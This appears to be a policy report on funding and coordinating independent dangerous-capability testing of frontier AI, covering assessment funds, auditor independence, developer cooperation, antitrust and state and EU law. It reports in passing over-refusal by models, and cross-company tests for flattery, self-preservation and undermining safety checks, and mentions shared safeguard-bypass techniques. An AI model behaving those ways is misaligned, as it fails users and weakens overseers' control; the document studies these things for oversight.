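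A funder can reduce crowding out by matching what developers spend. Suppose the foundation adds one dollar for every dollar that A puts into testing. Each dollar of testing then costs A 50 cents, so A keeps spending until its benefit from another dollar, 10/*X*, falls to 0.5, which happens when *X* is 20. A still pays $10 million, the foundation pays the other $10 million, and the total doubles. A plain grant of $10 million would have added nothing to the total. However, with matching, the foundation would be doubling the money for whatever tests A preferred. It could avoid this by matching only the money that A paid into a fund that somebody else controlled.

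### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the fullest proposal for such a fund. It uses the German TÜV system of safety inspection as a model. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded the first TÜV association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The paper also cites Enron as a warning, because the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud.

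Under the proposal, frontier AI companies would pay most of the money, and philanthropists could add to it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion at the time, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They note that this is close to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

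The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no company could reward a friendly one with repeat business. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Its independence would also reduce the antitrust risk of competitors pooling money. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, which another nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, initially ran.

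As further protections, Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors to have a record in adversarial testing and good internal security, to use methods from an approved list that changes over time, and to rotate away from a company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The proposal handles funding much better than access to models. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access, and they suggest encrypted analysis and secure test environments to protect developers' secrets. Those tools could make developers more willing to open their models, but they don't oblige them to. The sanctions have the same weakness, because a voluntary fund can expel a company that shuts out an assessor, but the company would then avoid both the assessment and the contribution.

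*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared six months later and reached a similar diagnosis. It would bar auditors from holding a direct financial stake in the companies they assess and from depending heavily on one client, keep consulting separate from auditing, and require a cooling-off period for people who move between the two sides. In other fields, auditors often have to worry once a client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would struggle to stay under either limit, since even with six equal clients it would get about 17% of its fees from each. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could also work for other kinds of client.

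The paper lists insurers, pools run by a regulator, business customers and industry-wide levies as possible payers for audits, but does not recommend one. It notes that there is little evidence on how well such alternatives work, and calls for progress towards one by the end of 2026. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain from any large increase in auditing, so their caution about payment models is more persuasive than their enthusiasm for audits.

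### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who pays an auditor comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat. The law already required yearly environmental audits of these plants, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor.

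The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, so auditors no longer competed for the plants' business. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did, so auditors wrongly passed at least 52% of plants. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

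The trial strongly supports taking the choice of assessor away from the company. It gives weaker support for pooled payment on its own, because it introduced random assignment, the pool and repeat measurements together and can't show how much each contributed. A fund that copied only the pool might get much less of the benefit.

Gujarat also had three advantages that AI testing lacks. The plants could not legally refuse an audit. Gujarat had enough qualified auditors for a random draw to be meaningful, whereas a draw between two virology evaluators would mean little. And an engineer could repeat a smoke reading and say with some confidence whether the auditor had been right, but if two evaluators disagree about how much a model helps a novice, the cause may be an honest difference in method.

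Repeat measurements are still the easiest part to copy. Reruns are cheap, so a fund could pay another team to repeat a random tenth of the tests and compare the scores. The oversight body that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for auditors could similarly have a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit.

### Two American levies

Since 2002, American companies that sell shares to the public have paid for a regulator of their auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it after Enron collapsed. Companies pay in proportion to their market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, approves the board's budget every year, and the 2025 budget was about $400 million. A company can't easily avoid the levy, because an auditor may not give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that is behind on its payments.

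The PCAOB levy funds the board, which inspects accounting firms' work, but companies still choose and pay those firms for their audits. The levy is therefore a good precedent for the "auditor of auditors" in *Frontier AI Auditing* but a poor one for the Assessment Fund. A levy protects a body from annual fights over public money but not from other political threats. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its duties to the SEC, although the provision did not survive in the Senate.

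Drug companies' payments to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are closer to the fund, because they pay for the reviews. Under a 1992 law, a company pays a fee when it applies to sell a new drug, about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026 for an application with clinical data. Companies also pay annual fees for drugs already on the market. Industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. The application fee is the same whether the FDA approves the drug or rejects it, and the company doesn't choose who reviews it.

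Industry instead has influence through the terms of the fees. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over what it will deliver in return, including target times for reviews. Reviews became much faster after 1992, which helped both the companies and patients waiting for good drugs.

Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines did harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the FDA disputed its data. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) compared drugs from before and after the fees began and found no significant difference in how many the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons. Both findings could be right, because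 decisions rushed just before a deadline could be worse than average even if the average had not worsened.

An AI fund should watch the schedule of assessments as closely as their findings. Developers that pay for assessments will want them to finish before the planned release date. If the fund's contract promises a result within five working days, one more than SecureBio had with Astra, even fully independent assessors may run out of time and miss a dangerous ability.

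Under the 1992 law, the FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for drug reviews above a floor that rises with inflation, so Congress can't use the industry's money to replace its own. An AI fund could similarly require each contributor to maintain its internal testing budget. Developers would then have to report that budget, which few do now.

### Who would control the fund

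A fund that collects in proportion to company size will depend on its largest members. Suppose five companies have capital spending of $100 billion, $100 billion, $60 billion, $21 billion and $19 billion. At 0.05% of that spending, they would contribute $150 million in total, including $50 million from each of the top two. Either of those two could cut the fund's income by a third by leaving. They would have influence even without a seat on the board, because the fund's managers would know this when they decided how strict an assessor to send.

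Members could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance, so that the fund could finish its work even if one left. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests other protections for its oversight body that would also suit a fund, including varied sources of money, several governments with the power to appoint and remove board members, and substantial representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The last of these seems especially useful, because evaluators could capture a fund too if they sat on its board and decided on grants to themselves and their friends.

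Even with a well-run fund, an evaluator that now has to please several developers and foundations would have to please the fund's managers instead. If the fund grew large and foundations withdrew because they thought the problem was solved, an evaluator out of favour with the managers would have nowhere else to seek funding. It would be safer for the fund to provide, say, no more than half of any evaluator's income.

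### How large a levy, and on what

An advantage of Koivula and Tlaie's 0.05% rate is that contributions would grow as companies built more. But capital spending is an awkward measure of how much danger a company creates. A developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending, while the cloud company that owns them may have a great deal and train no frontier models. A company that uses the same data centres for advertising, search and AI would have to decide how much of the cost to assign to general-purpose AI, and would save money by assigning less.

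A levy on revenue would be easier to check, but a laboratory with a very capable model and no customers would pay nothing. A fee for each new model, like the FDA's, would match the amount of evaluation work more closely, but it would give developers a reason to call a major new model an update.

A better way to set the amount would be to add up the cost of the tests the field lacks. Financial audit fees don't help, because the cost of checking a company's accounts is a poor guide to the cost of testing for biological weapons. Two laboratory trials a year on the scale of Hong and colleagues' would cost $3.8 million, and twenty new methods at the illustrative price of $500,000 each would cost $10 million. Five companies contributing $10 million each, the low end of the proposal, would raise $50 million, enough to cover both and leave $36 million for running tests and checking results.

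Developers would still find it hard to agree on the amount if the fund were voluntary. In the five-developer example, payments in proportion to each developer's stake left four of the five worse off than if they had let A pay. Those four would be tempted to stay out of the fund and read its published findings for free.

### More money, more tests or better coverage?

If a levy raised a lot of money, evaluators could run out of people to hire before they ran out of useful tests to run. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised evaluation organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. Barnes wrote in her earlier post that METR's recruiting depended partly on fundraising, because AI companies paid so much. METR has raised far more money since then, but Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it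 has still struggled to hire enough researchers.

A shortage of staff could weaken a fund. Suppose evaluators spend all their money on staff, and the number of qualified people willing to do the work rises with the square root of pay. If the fund doubles the evaluators' budget, pay rises by about 59% and the number of staff by about 26%, so most of the new money goes to raises for people who would have done the work anyway. Over a longer period, the fund would do better because higher pay would attract biologists and security experts to train as evaluators. A fund with a steady income could also promise them a career, which a single large grant could not do as well.

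Those extra staff might still leave the same dangers untested. Suppose the fund pays for 20 assessments a year and lets each assessor choose the subject. If most of the available assessors specialise in hacking, the fund could easily pay for 15 good hacking tests and none on the laboratory steps where novices are most likely to get stuck. Koivula and Tlaie give the fund the power to choose assessors but say much less about choosing subjects. To improve coverage, the fund would need a list of gaps and a budget for each. It would then both assign tests and pay for them, which is what the more expensive tests need.

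The fund could also pay for independent second methods, which developers have little reason to build, and for tests of models from companies that had not contributed. It could hire an evaluator the same day a non-member published its model's weights. But if the non-member kept its model closed, the fund might have nothing to test until the model went on sale, even with money and evaluators ready.

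## Can developers pool the work among themselves?

Developers could also cooperate without an independent fund by splitting the cost of shared methods, exchanging findings or testing one another's models. Such agreements only help if the companies keep them while competing for the same customers.

### When rivals keep their promises

In the five-developer example, with stakes of 10, 4, 4, 1 and 1, developer A pays for $10 million of testing and the others pay nothing. Doubling the total to $20 million would be worth $6.9 million to A, $2.8 million each to B and C, and $0.7 million each to D and E. If the five split the $20 million equally, each would pay $4 million. A would pay less than before, but the other four would pay more than they gained and would refuse. All five would be better off if A paid $14.2 million, B and C paid $2.3 million each, and D and E paid $0.6 million each.

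Suppose they agree on those shares for every year from now on, and B then stops paying. Total testing falls to $17.7 million, which costs B about $0.5 million in lost benefit, but B saves $2.3 million and comes out $1.8 million ahead that year. If the others respond by returning to the old arrangement, in which only A pays, B loses $0.47 million in every later year. Let *δ* be the value B places today on a dollar it will receive next year. The later losses are then worth 0.47 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) to B today, so B keeps paying only if

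0.47 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1.81, which gives *δ* ≥ 0.79

| Developer | Share of the $20 million | Yearly gain from the agreement | Gain from cheating for one year | Smallest *δ* at which it keeps paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 0.53 |
| B and C, each | 2.3 | 0.47 | 1.8 | 0.79 |
| D and E, each | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

James Friedman showed in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) that rivals can cooperate without a contract if they deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future.

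The value of *δ* also depends on how likely the arrangement is to last. If B discounts next year's money by 10% and sees a 20% chance that the industry will have changed too much for the deal to matter, its *δ* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and it stops paying. AI developers may well have a low *δ* for similar reasons. A company that expects to win the race or run out of money within two years has little reason to protect an agreement whose benefits come slowly.

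Cheating must also be visible. If the others need two years to notice that B has stopped paying, B cheats unless its *δ* is above 0.89. It helps that there are few leading developers and that they release models every few months. But their system cards list tests but not budgets, so a developer could count ordinary product testing as its contribution without outsiders knowing.

### Making a pledge conditional

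B is tempted to cheat because the others will pay this year whether or not B does. Its $2.3 million raises the total only from $17.7 million to $20 million, which is worth about $0.5 million to B. Suppose instead that each developer gives its share to a trusted third party, which spends the money only if all five pay and otherwise returns it. If B expects the others to pay, its best choice is now to pay too, because doing so raises the total from $10 million to $20 million, which is worth $2.8 million to B. This holds even if the five never deal with one another again. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) analyses this kind of fundraising, with a target and refunds.

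A conditional pledge only works if the other developers believe it would be withdrawn. If D and E refuse to pay, the other three would still have $18.8 million between them and would each still gain, so they would have no good reason to cancel. D and E know this, so they can refuse and get the benefit of the extra testing for free. But if B refuses, the total falls to $17.7 million, and C, D and E would each pay slightly more than they gained. They would withdraw, so B has to take the condition seriously. It would probably be easier for A, B and C to make their pledges depend only on one another, without waiting for D and E.

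Conditional pledges can also lower standards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This protects a careful company from falling behind a careless one, but it also lets one careless company loosen the rules for others.

Mengesha also reports experiments on climate cooperation, in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know how much was enough, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI developers don't know how much testing is enough either. A pledge to do a specific job avoids some of this uncertainty. One developer could promise to build a test of cell culture skills if another builds one for assembling genetic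 material. Each could check whether the other's test existed and worked, but checking a promise to spend $2.3 million would be much harder.

### A consortium to organise the evaluators

In 2023, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a permanent body that developers, evaluators and governments would use to organise testing. They wanted it to solve several coordination failures:

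- Outside evaluators were few, and most had close ties to the companies they tested.
- If developers could choose their evaluators, the least demanding ones would win the most business.
- Evaluators might crowd into one danger, such as deception, and leave another untested.
- Evaluators had no shared channel for reporting faulty methods or dangerous findings.
- Nobody had worked out how developers should respond together when a test found something alarming.

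A central consortium would also save a lot of negotiation. If six developers, ten evaluators and five governments each dealt separately with everyone in the other two groups, they would need 140 relationships, compared with 21 if each dealt only with the consortium.

A developer would apply to the consortium before training an advanced model. The consortium would judge, mainly from the computing power involved, whether the model would push the limits of what AI can do. If so, it would assign the testing to evaluators it had certified for particular dangers, and each evaluator would recommend approving or rejecting the model. Less advanced models would face equally strict tests, but evaluators would not have to search as hard for new and unexpected abilities. The consortium would limit the number of certificates so that evaluators competed on quality, and set the price of each kind of test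 so that enough of them chose to test for neglected dangers.

This is one of the few proposals that would decide who tests what, but parts of it conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want more diverse evaluators, yet a cap on certificates would keep newcomers out. They accept that fixing prices might require an antitrust exemption. They leave open who would pay, and consider developer fees, government subsidies, a mix, or contributions like those to the CERN physics laboratory, where richer countries pay more but every country has one vote.

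They also list ways the consortium could fail. It could become a lobby for its members, or a standards body whose standards nobody follows. Some firms might join only to learn from the others, and a consortium that relied heavily on one member could collapse if that member left. The last risk is serious in the five-developer example, where developer A would pay 71% of the budget even under the shares that suit everyone.

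Three years later, no organisation seems to do all of this work. The British taskforce that the paper hoped to complement has become AISI, which tests models itself. Government institutes have formed a network, and evaluators have agreed on a standard for access, but none of these bodies certifies evaluators or assigns them to models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had suggested that, if support was weak, the effort could start with agreed standards, or with a few evaluators and one willing developer. METR's pilot with four companies went somewhat further, though METR ran it alone and any of the companies could leave.

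### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The closest thing to a developers' consortium is the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a US House of Representatives committee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Meserole also said the Forum has a policy against lobbying, which addresses one of the dangers that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member.

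In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, restricted to members, and limited to three subjects: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or hacking. The last subject covers the findings of dangerous capability evaluations, so members now have a private way to share results that would be hazardous to publish.

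The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared information on all three subjects, including collections of techniques for bypassing safeguards. The Forum also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on questions that could have harmless or harmful uses. It planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and to share tools too sensitive for public release. If the datasets are good, several companies could use them instead of each building the same test.

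The update doesn't give the number of items members shared or show whether some contributed much more than others. The agreement doesn't require anyone to run a test, so a member could read everything without contributing. Free-riders are easier to spot in a club of six than in a large industry, but only if someone tracks contributions. The Forum could publish yearly totals without naming contributors, which would give outsiders some evidence that the agreement is working.

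Members could have used this channel to warn each other about the faulty test environment at Irregular. All four developers known to be affected belonged to the Forum, and the agreement was over a year old, yet no known warning passed through it. The agreement covers flaws in models and threats to them, and a supplier's mistake doesn't fit neatly. Adding faults in test environments as a fourth subject would take little effort, and sharing them would reveal little about anyone's product.

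The Frontier Model Forum's other pooled project is its AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in late 2023. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund had over $10 million, and the recipients announced in December 2025 were chosen from more than 100 proposals. The fund pays for independent safety research and standardised outside evaluations. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page reports two rounds of grants and says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

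This is a small sum for these companies. If the four founding developers had split the whole amount equally, each would have contributed about $2.5 million over more than two years. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed assessment fund would have raised at least that much from each company every three months. The fund's administration has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, which first ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum now manages the fund itself.

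The clearest success of pooling is probably Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices, which the Forum helped fund and its members helped run. The trial was unusually well suited to pooling because it used harmless materials and models that were already commercially available.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Each then published a report called *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). For the tests, both companies switched off some of the outer safeguards that normally block harmful requests.

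Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety checks. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying, and cooperated more readily with simulated users who wanted help with drugs or weapons. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were good at putting the developer's instructions ahead of a user's but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting tricks meant to get past their safeguards. On factual questions, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

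Neither company would have got quite this picture from its own tests, and each published results that partly favoured its rival. But the exercise mainly measured what the models were willing to do. Neither company tested how far its rival's models could help a novice in a laboratory or break into a network, so the exercise did little to reduce the gaps and duplication in dangerous capability evaluations.

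Extending this cross-testing to dangerous capabilities would be awkward. When Anthropic tests an OpenAI model, its questions pass through OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could end up training on them if it stores them. Contamination could ruin a secret set of virology questions, though it matters less for a test of flattery. The two companies would need either a promise to delete the records and a way to verify it, or a third party to run both companies' tests in a sealed environment.

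In a November 2025 legal study, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead notes another limit of the tests, which came too late to affect a release because the models were already public. Felstead mentions only the one exercise, and it isn't clear that the companies repeated it. By autumn 2026 they were putting more effort into outside evaluators, some of whom, including METR, have access to both companies' models. Such an evaluator can compare the two companies without either showing its unreleased models to the other.

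### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, so developers have to be careful about agreements with one another. The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, whatever the reason for them. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

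Felstead thinks most joint safety work would survive antitrust scrutiny. If developers design tests together, attack one another's models to find weaknesses, or exchange incident reports, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and might well approve. The legal risks rise when they exchange release dates or prices, or agree to delay a product. For example, two developers could probably share a virology test, but an agreement that neither will release a model until both have passed it looks much more like a restriction on output.

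The difficulty is greatest for the scheme that *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes, in which all the developers pause work on similar models if one developer's model fails an evaluation. The paper gives four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

| Version | Who decides | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
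| Contract | Developers promise one another that they will pause | High, because courts may see an agreement to restrict output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer promises the same auditor that it will pause when told to | Considerable, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| Law | The government requires the pause | None |

A pause required by law carries no antitrust risk, but developers can't adopt it themselves. Of the three versions they could adopt, the voluntary one has the least legal risk but is the easiest to abandon. The contract would create the conditional pledge that makes cooperation worthwhile in the five-developer example, but a court would scrutinize its promise to hold back products.

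Developers say legal uncertainty itself discourages them. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are lawful. That December the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had stood since 2000. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer protections for companies that share information. A month later Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies could share under antitrust and export control law.

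I think developers are right to be nervous about pauses, but antitrust explains much less about why they keep testing methods private. A scoring rubric contains no prices or release dates, and Forum members have shared sensitive findings for over a year under rules they consider lawful. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over a plan. Felstead knew of no frontier developer that had requested one. He suspects companies fear that the department's refusal to answer would leave them worse off. That is plausible, but a company that badly wanted to share its tests would have a reason to take that risk.

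### Safe harbours and their dangers

Congress has already reduced the legal risk of some joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason. Partners that notify the government also pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, instead of the usual triple damages. Felstead thinks the act covers joint work on testing methods. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so he suggests a narrow amendment for pauses that are temporary, open to review, and tied to specific dangers.

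He also supports an exemption modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information or assistance to prevent or investigate a serious risk from a frontier model, while letting the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Such protection can be fragile. Congress let the 2015 law expire at the end of September 2025 before reviving it with a short extension.

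Agreements presented as serving public safety can also undermine it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled the case without admitting this. Talks between engineers at Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler began as ordinary technical cooperation, but the companies went on to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for that agreement.

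AI developers could do something similar. Five companies might adopt a common standard of three biology tests per model, with an understanding that none will embarrass the others by running ten. A safe harbour should therefore protect agreements that set a minimum amount of testing, but not agreements that set a maximum. Each member would stay free to run more tests and to publish that it had.

### Chipmakers and nuclear operators

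Sematech is the best-studied case of American rivals pooling research with government funding. Fourteen chipmakers founded it in 1987, when Japanese companies were overtaking them, and the federal government contributed about $100 million a year. Members paid dues based on their chip sales and sent some of their engineers to work there.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, estimated how the consortium affected its members' own research spending. Spending should have risen if the consortium mainly made members keep a promise to invest in knowledge that everyone could use, and fallen if it mainly let them share work that each had been doing separately. They found that spending fell by about 9%, or roughly $300 million a year across the members.

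Members' lower research spending could be a success or a failure. Irwin and Klenow lean towards the explanation that members duplicated less work and so did the same research for less money. But free-riding would also lower spending, and a budget figure can't distinguish the two. The estimate also compares members with chipmakers that chose not to join, which may have differed in other ways. If AI developers pooled their testing and their budgets fell, outsiders would need to know how many dangers and models the tests covered to judge the result.

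Sematech also had trouble getting competitors to share their manufacturing secrets, and it moved towards helping the companies that made their equipment. Three members left in the early 1990s, partly because they disliked the change. AI developers may follow a similar path, since they seem more willing to use the same outside suppliers of tests, such as SecureBio, than to share their own methods with a rival.

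In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Joseph Rees's study, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes their motive. One more accident at the worst-run plant could have shut down the whole industry, so every utility had a stake in how the others ran their reactors.

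INPO sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant every couple of years. It gives the plant a confidential grade and presents the results to the industry's chief executives, so a company with a poor grade is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades. The average reactor had roughly seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is unclear how much because the federal regulator tightened its rules in the same years.

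INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator found operators asleep in the control room and shut the plant down. INPO then pressed the company's board for changes, and senior executives left. Peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shown it would shut a plant down. King and Lenox (2000) found a similar pattern in the chemical industry, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Companies that joined Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme that had no real penalties at the time, improved more slowly than those that didn't.

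Two differences make INPO hard for AI developers to copy. American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so a company lost nothing by telling another how to run a reactor safely. Utilities could also usually pass the cost on to their customers. An AI developer that teaches a rival how to elicit a model's full abilities may lose business to it. And AI has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island, though the attack on Hugging Face and the breaches at Irregular's clients have probably made developers more aware that one company's failure can hurt them all.

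INPO's confidential grades would be easier to copy. METR avoided obvious comparisons in its public report on four companies, partly to protect its relationships with them. It could instead privately show each chief executive how their company's testing ranked, without naming the other companies. This would reveal very little commercial information, and a chief executive who learned that their company ranked last might improve its testing. But without an insurer or regulator to act on the grade, the executive could also ignore it.

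## Can law make developers test, share and pay?

INPO's criticism of badly run nuclear plants had more effect after the federal regulator shut one down. Laws could give AI developers' voluntary arrangements similar backing. Lawmakers have four main tools. They can require developers to test models, to disclose the results, and to share test data and split its cost, and they can hold developers liable for harm.

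| Legal tool | Incentive it changes | What it can make worse or leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Free-riding, because a developer can't leave the test to its rivals | Duplication, if every developer has to build its own test |
| Duty to disclose | Secrecy, because silence breaks the law | Free-riding, because rivals can read the results without paying |
| Duty to share data and split its cost | Duplication, and free-riding on shared methods | Works only if developers need the data |
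| Liability | Free-riding, because the developer bears more of the harm it causes | Secrecy, because a written warning may become evidence in court |

None of these tools determines who tests what, so a law has to provide for that separately, for example by letting an agency choose which company runs a test.

A duty to disclose test results can reduce testing if the law doesn't also require testing, because a developer may avoid running a test whose result it would have to publish. If the law requires testing but not disclosure, a developer can run an easy test without outsiders knowing.

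### Europe's duty to test

The European Union imposes the strongest duty to test. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks it finds. If the developer doesn't comply, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

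A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

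Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. One exception covers developers that searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Qualified evaluators are few, so this exception could excuse many developers, and it gives them no reason to help train more evaluators.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would add risk. The older model can in principle belong to a rival, so several companies could rely on one company's expensive evaluation. But the developer must know the older model well enough to compare the two. The Code assumes that developers know their own models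 this well, while a rival would have to share private details of its model's design and safeguards. The exception will probably save work mainly on a developer's own minor updates.

The European rules ensure that somebody looks at each listed danger for each covered model. They don't specify whether five developers should build five virology tests or share one. The Code's opening principles mention the advantages of sharing evaluation methods, but none of its commitments requires sharing. The EU AI Office receives a report on each signatory's model around the time of release, so it holds much of the information that a body assigning tests to developers would need. It could publish a list of the dangers that developers test least without naming any developer.

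### Disclosure and audits in the American states

American states have relied mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical, apart from an audit that only Illinois requires. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6.

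Under these laws, each developer writes its own framework, so it decides how to test for a danger and how much effort to put into the tests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but sets no minimum for their role. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes it riskier to promise anything specific.

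The annual audits begin in 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict its notes. An Illinois auditor will have this access by law, whereas METR needed Anthropic's consent. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and, as far as confidentiality allows, describe and justify each redaction. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the audit system that failed.

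Two smaller provisions may do more for coverage than the audit. Large developers must publish their assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, so a researcher could compile a table of who tested which model for which danger. They must also send the state a summary, every three months by default, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover models that a test before public release would miss.

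Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so three violations would cost at most $7 million. If a study cost $10 million, a developer would save money by paying the fines instead. But under the European rules, a company with $40 billion in annual sales could face a fine of $1.2 billion, and even a 1% chance of paying it would cost $12 million on average.

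### Verifiers, a federal draft and the White House accord

California has also passed SB 813, which covers organizations that assess AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must take steps by January 1, 2028 to select and regulate these "independent verification organizations", which will also identify suitable metrics and methods. Working groups will help identify standards, and the verifiers will report to the legislature every year. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, so no developer has to hire a verifier. A related bill, AB 1405, provides for a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters.

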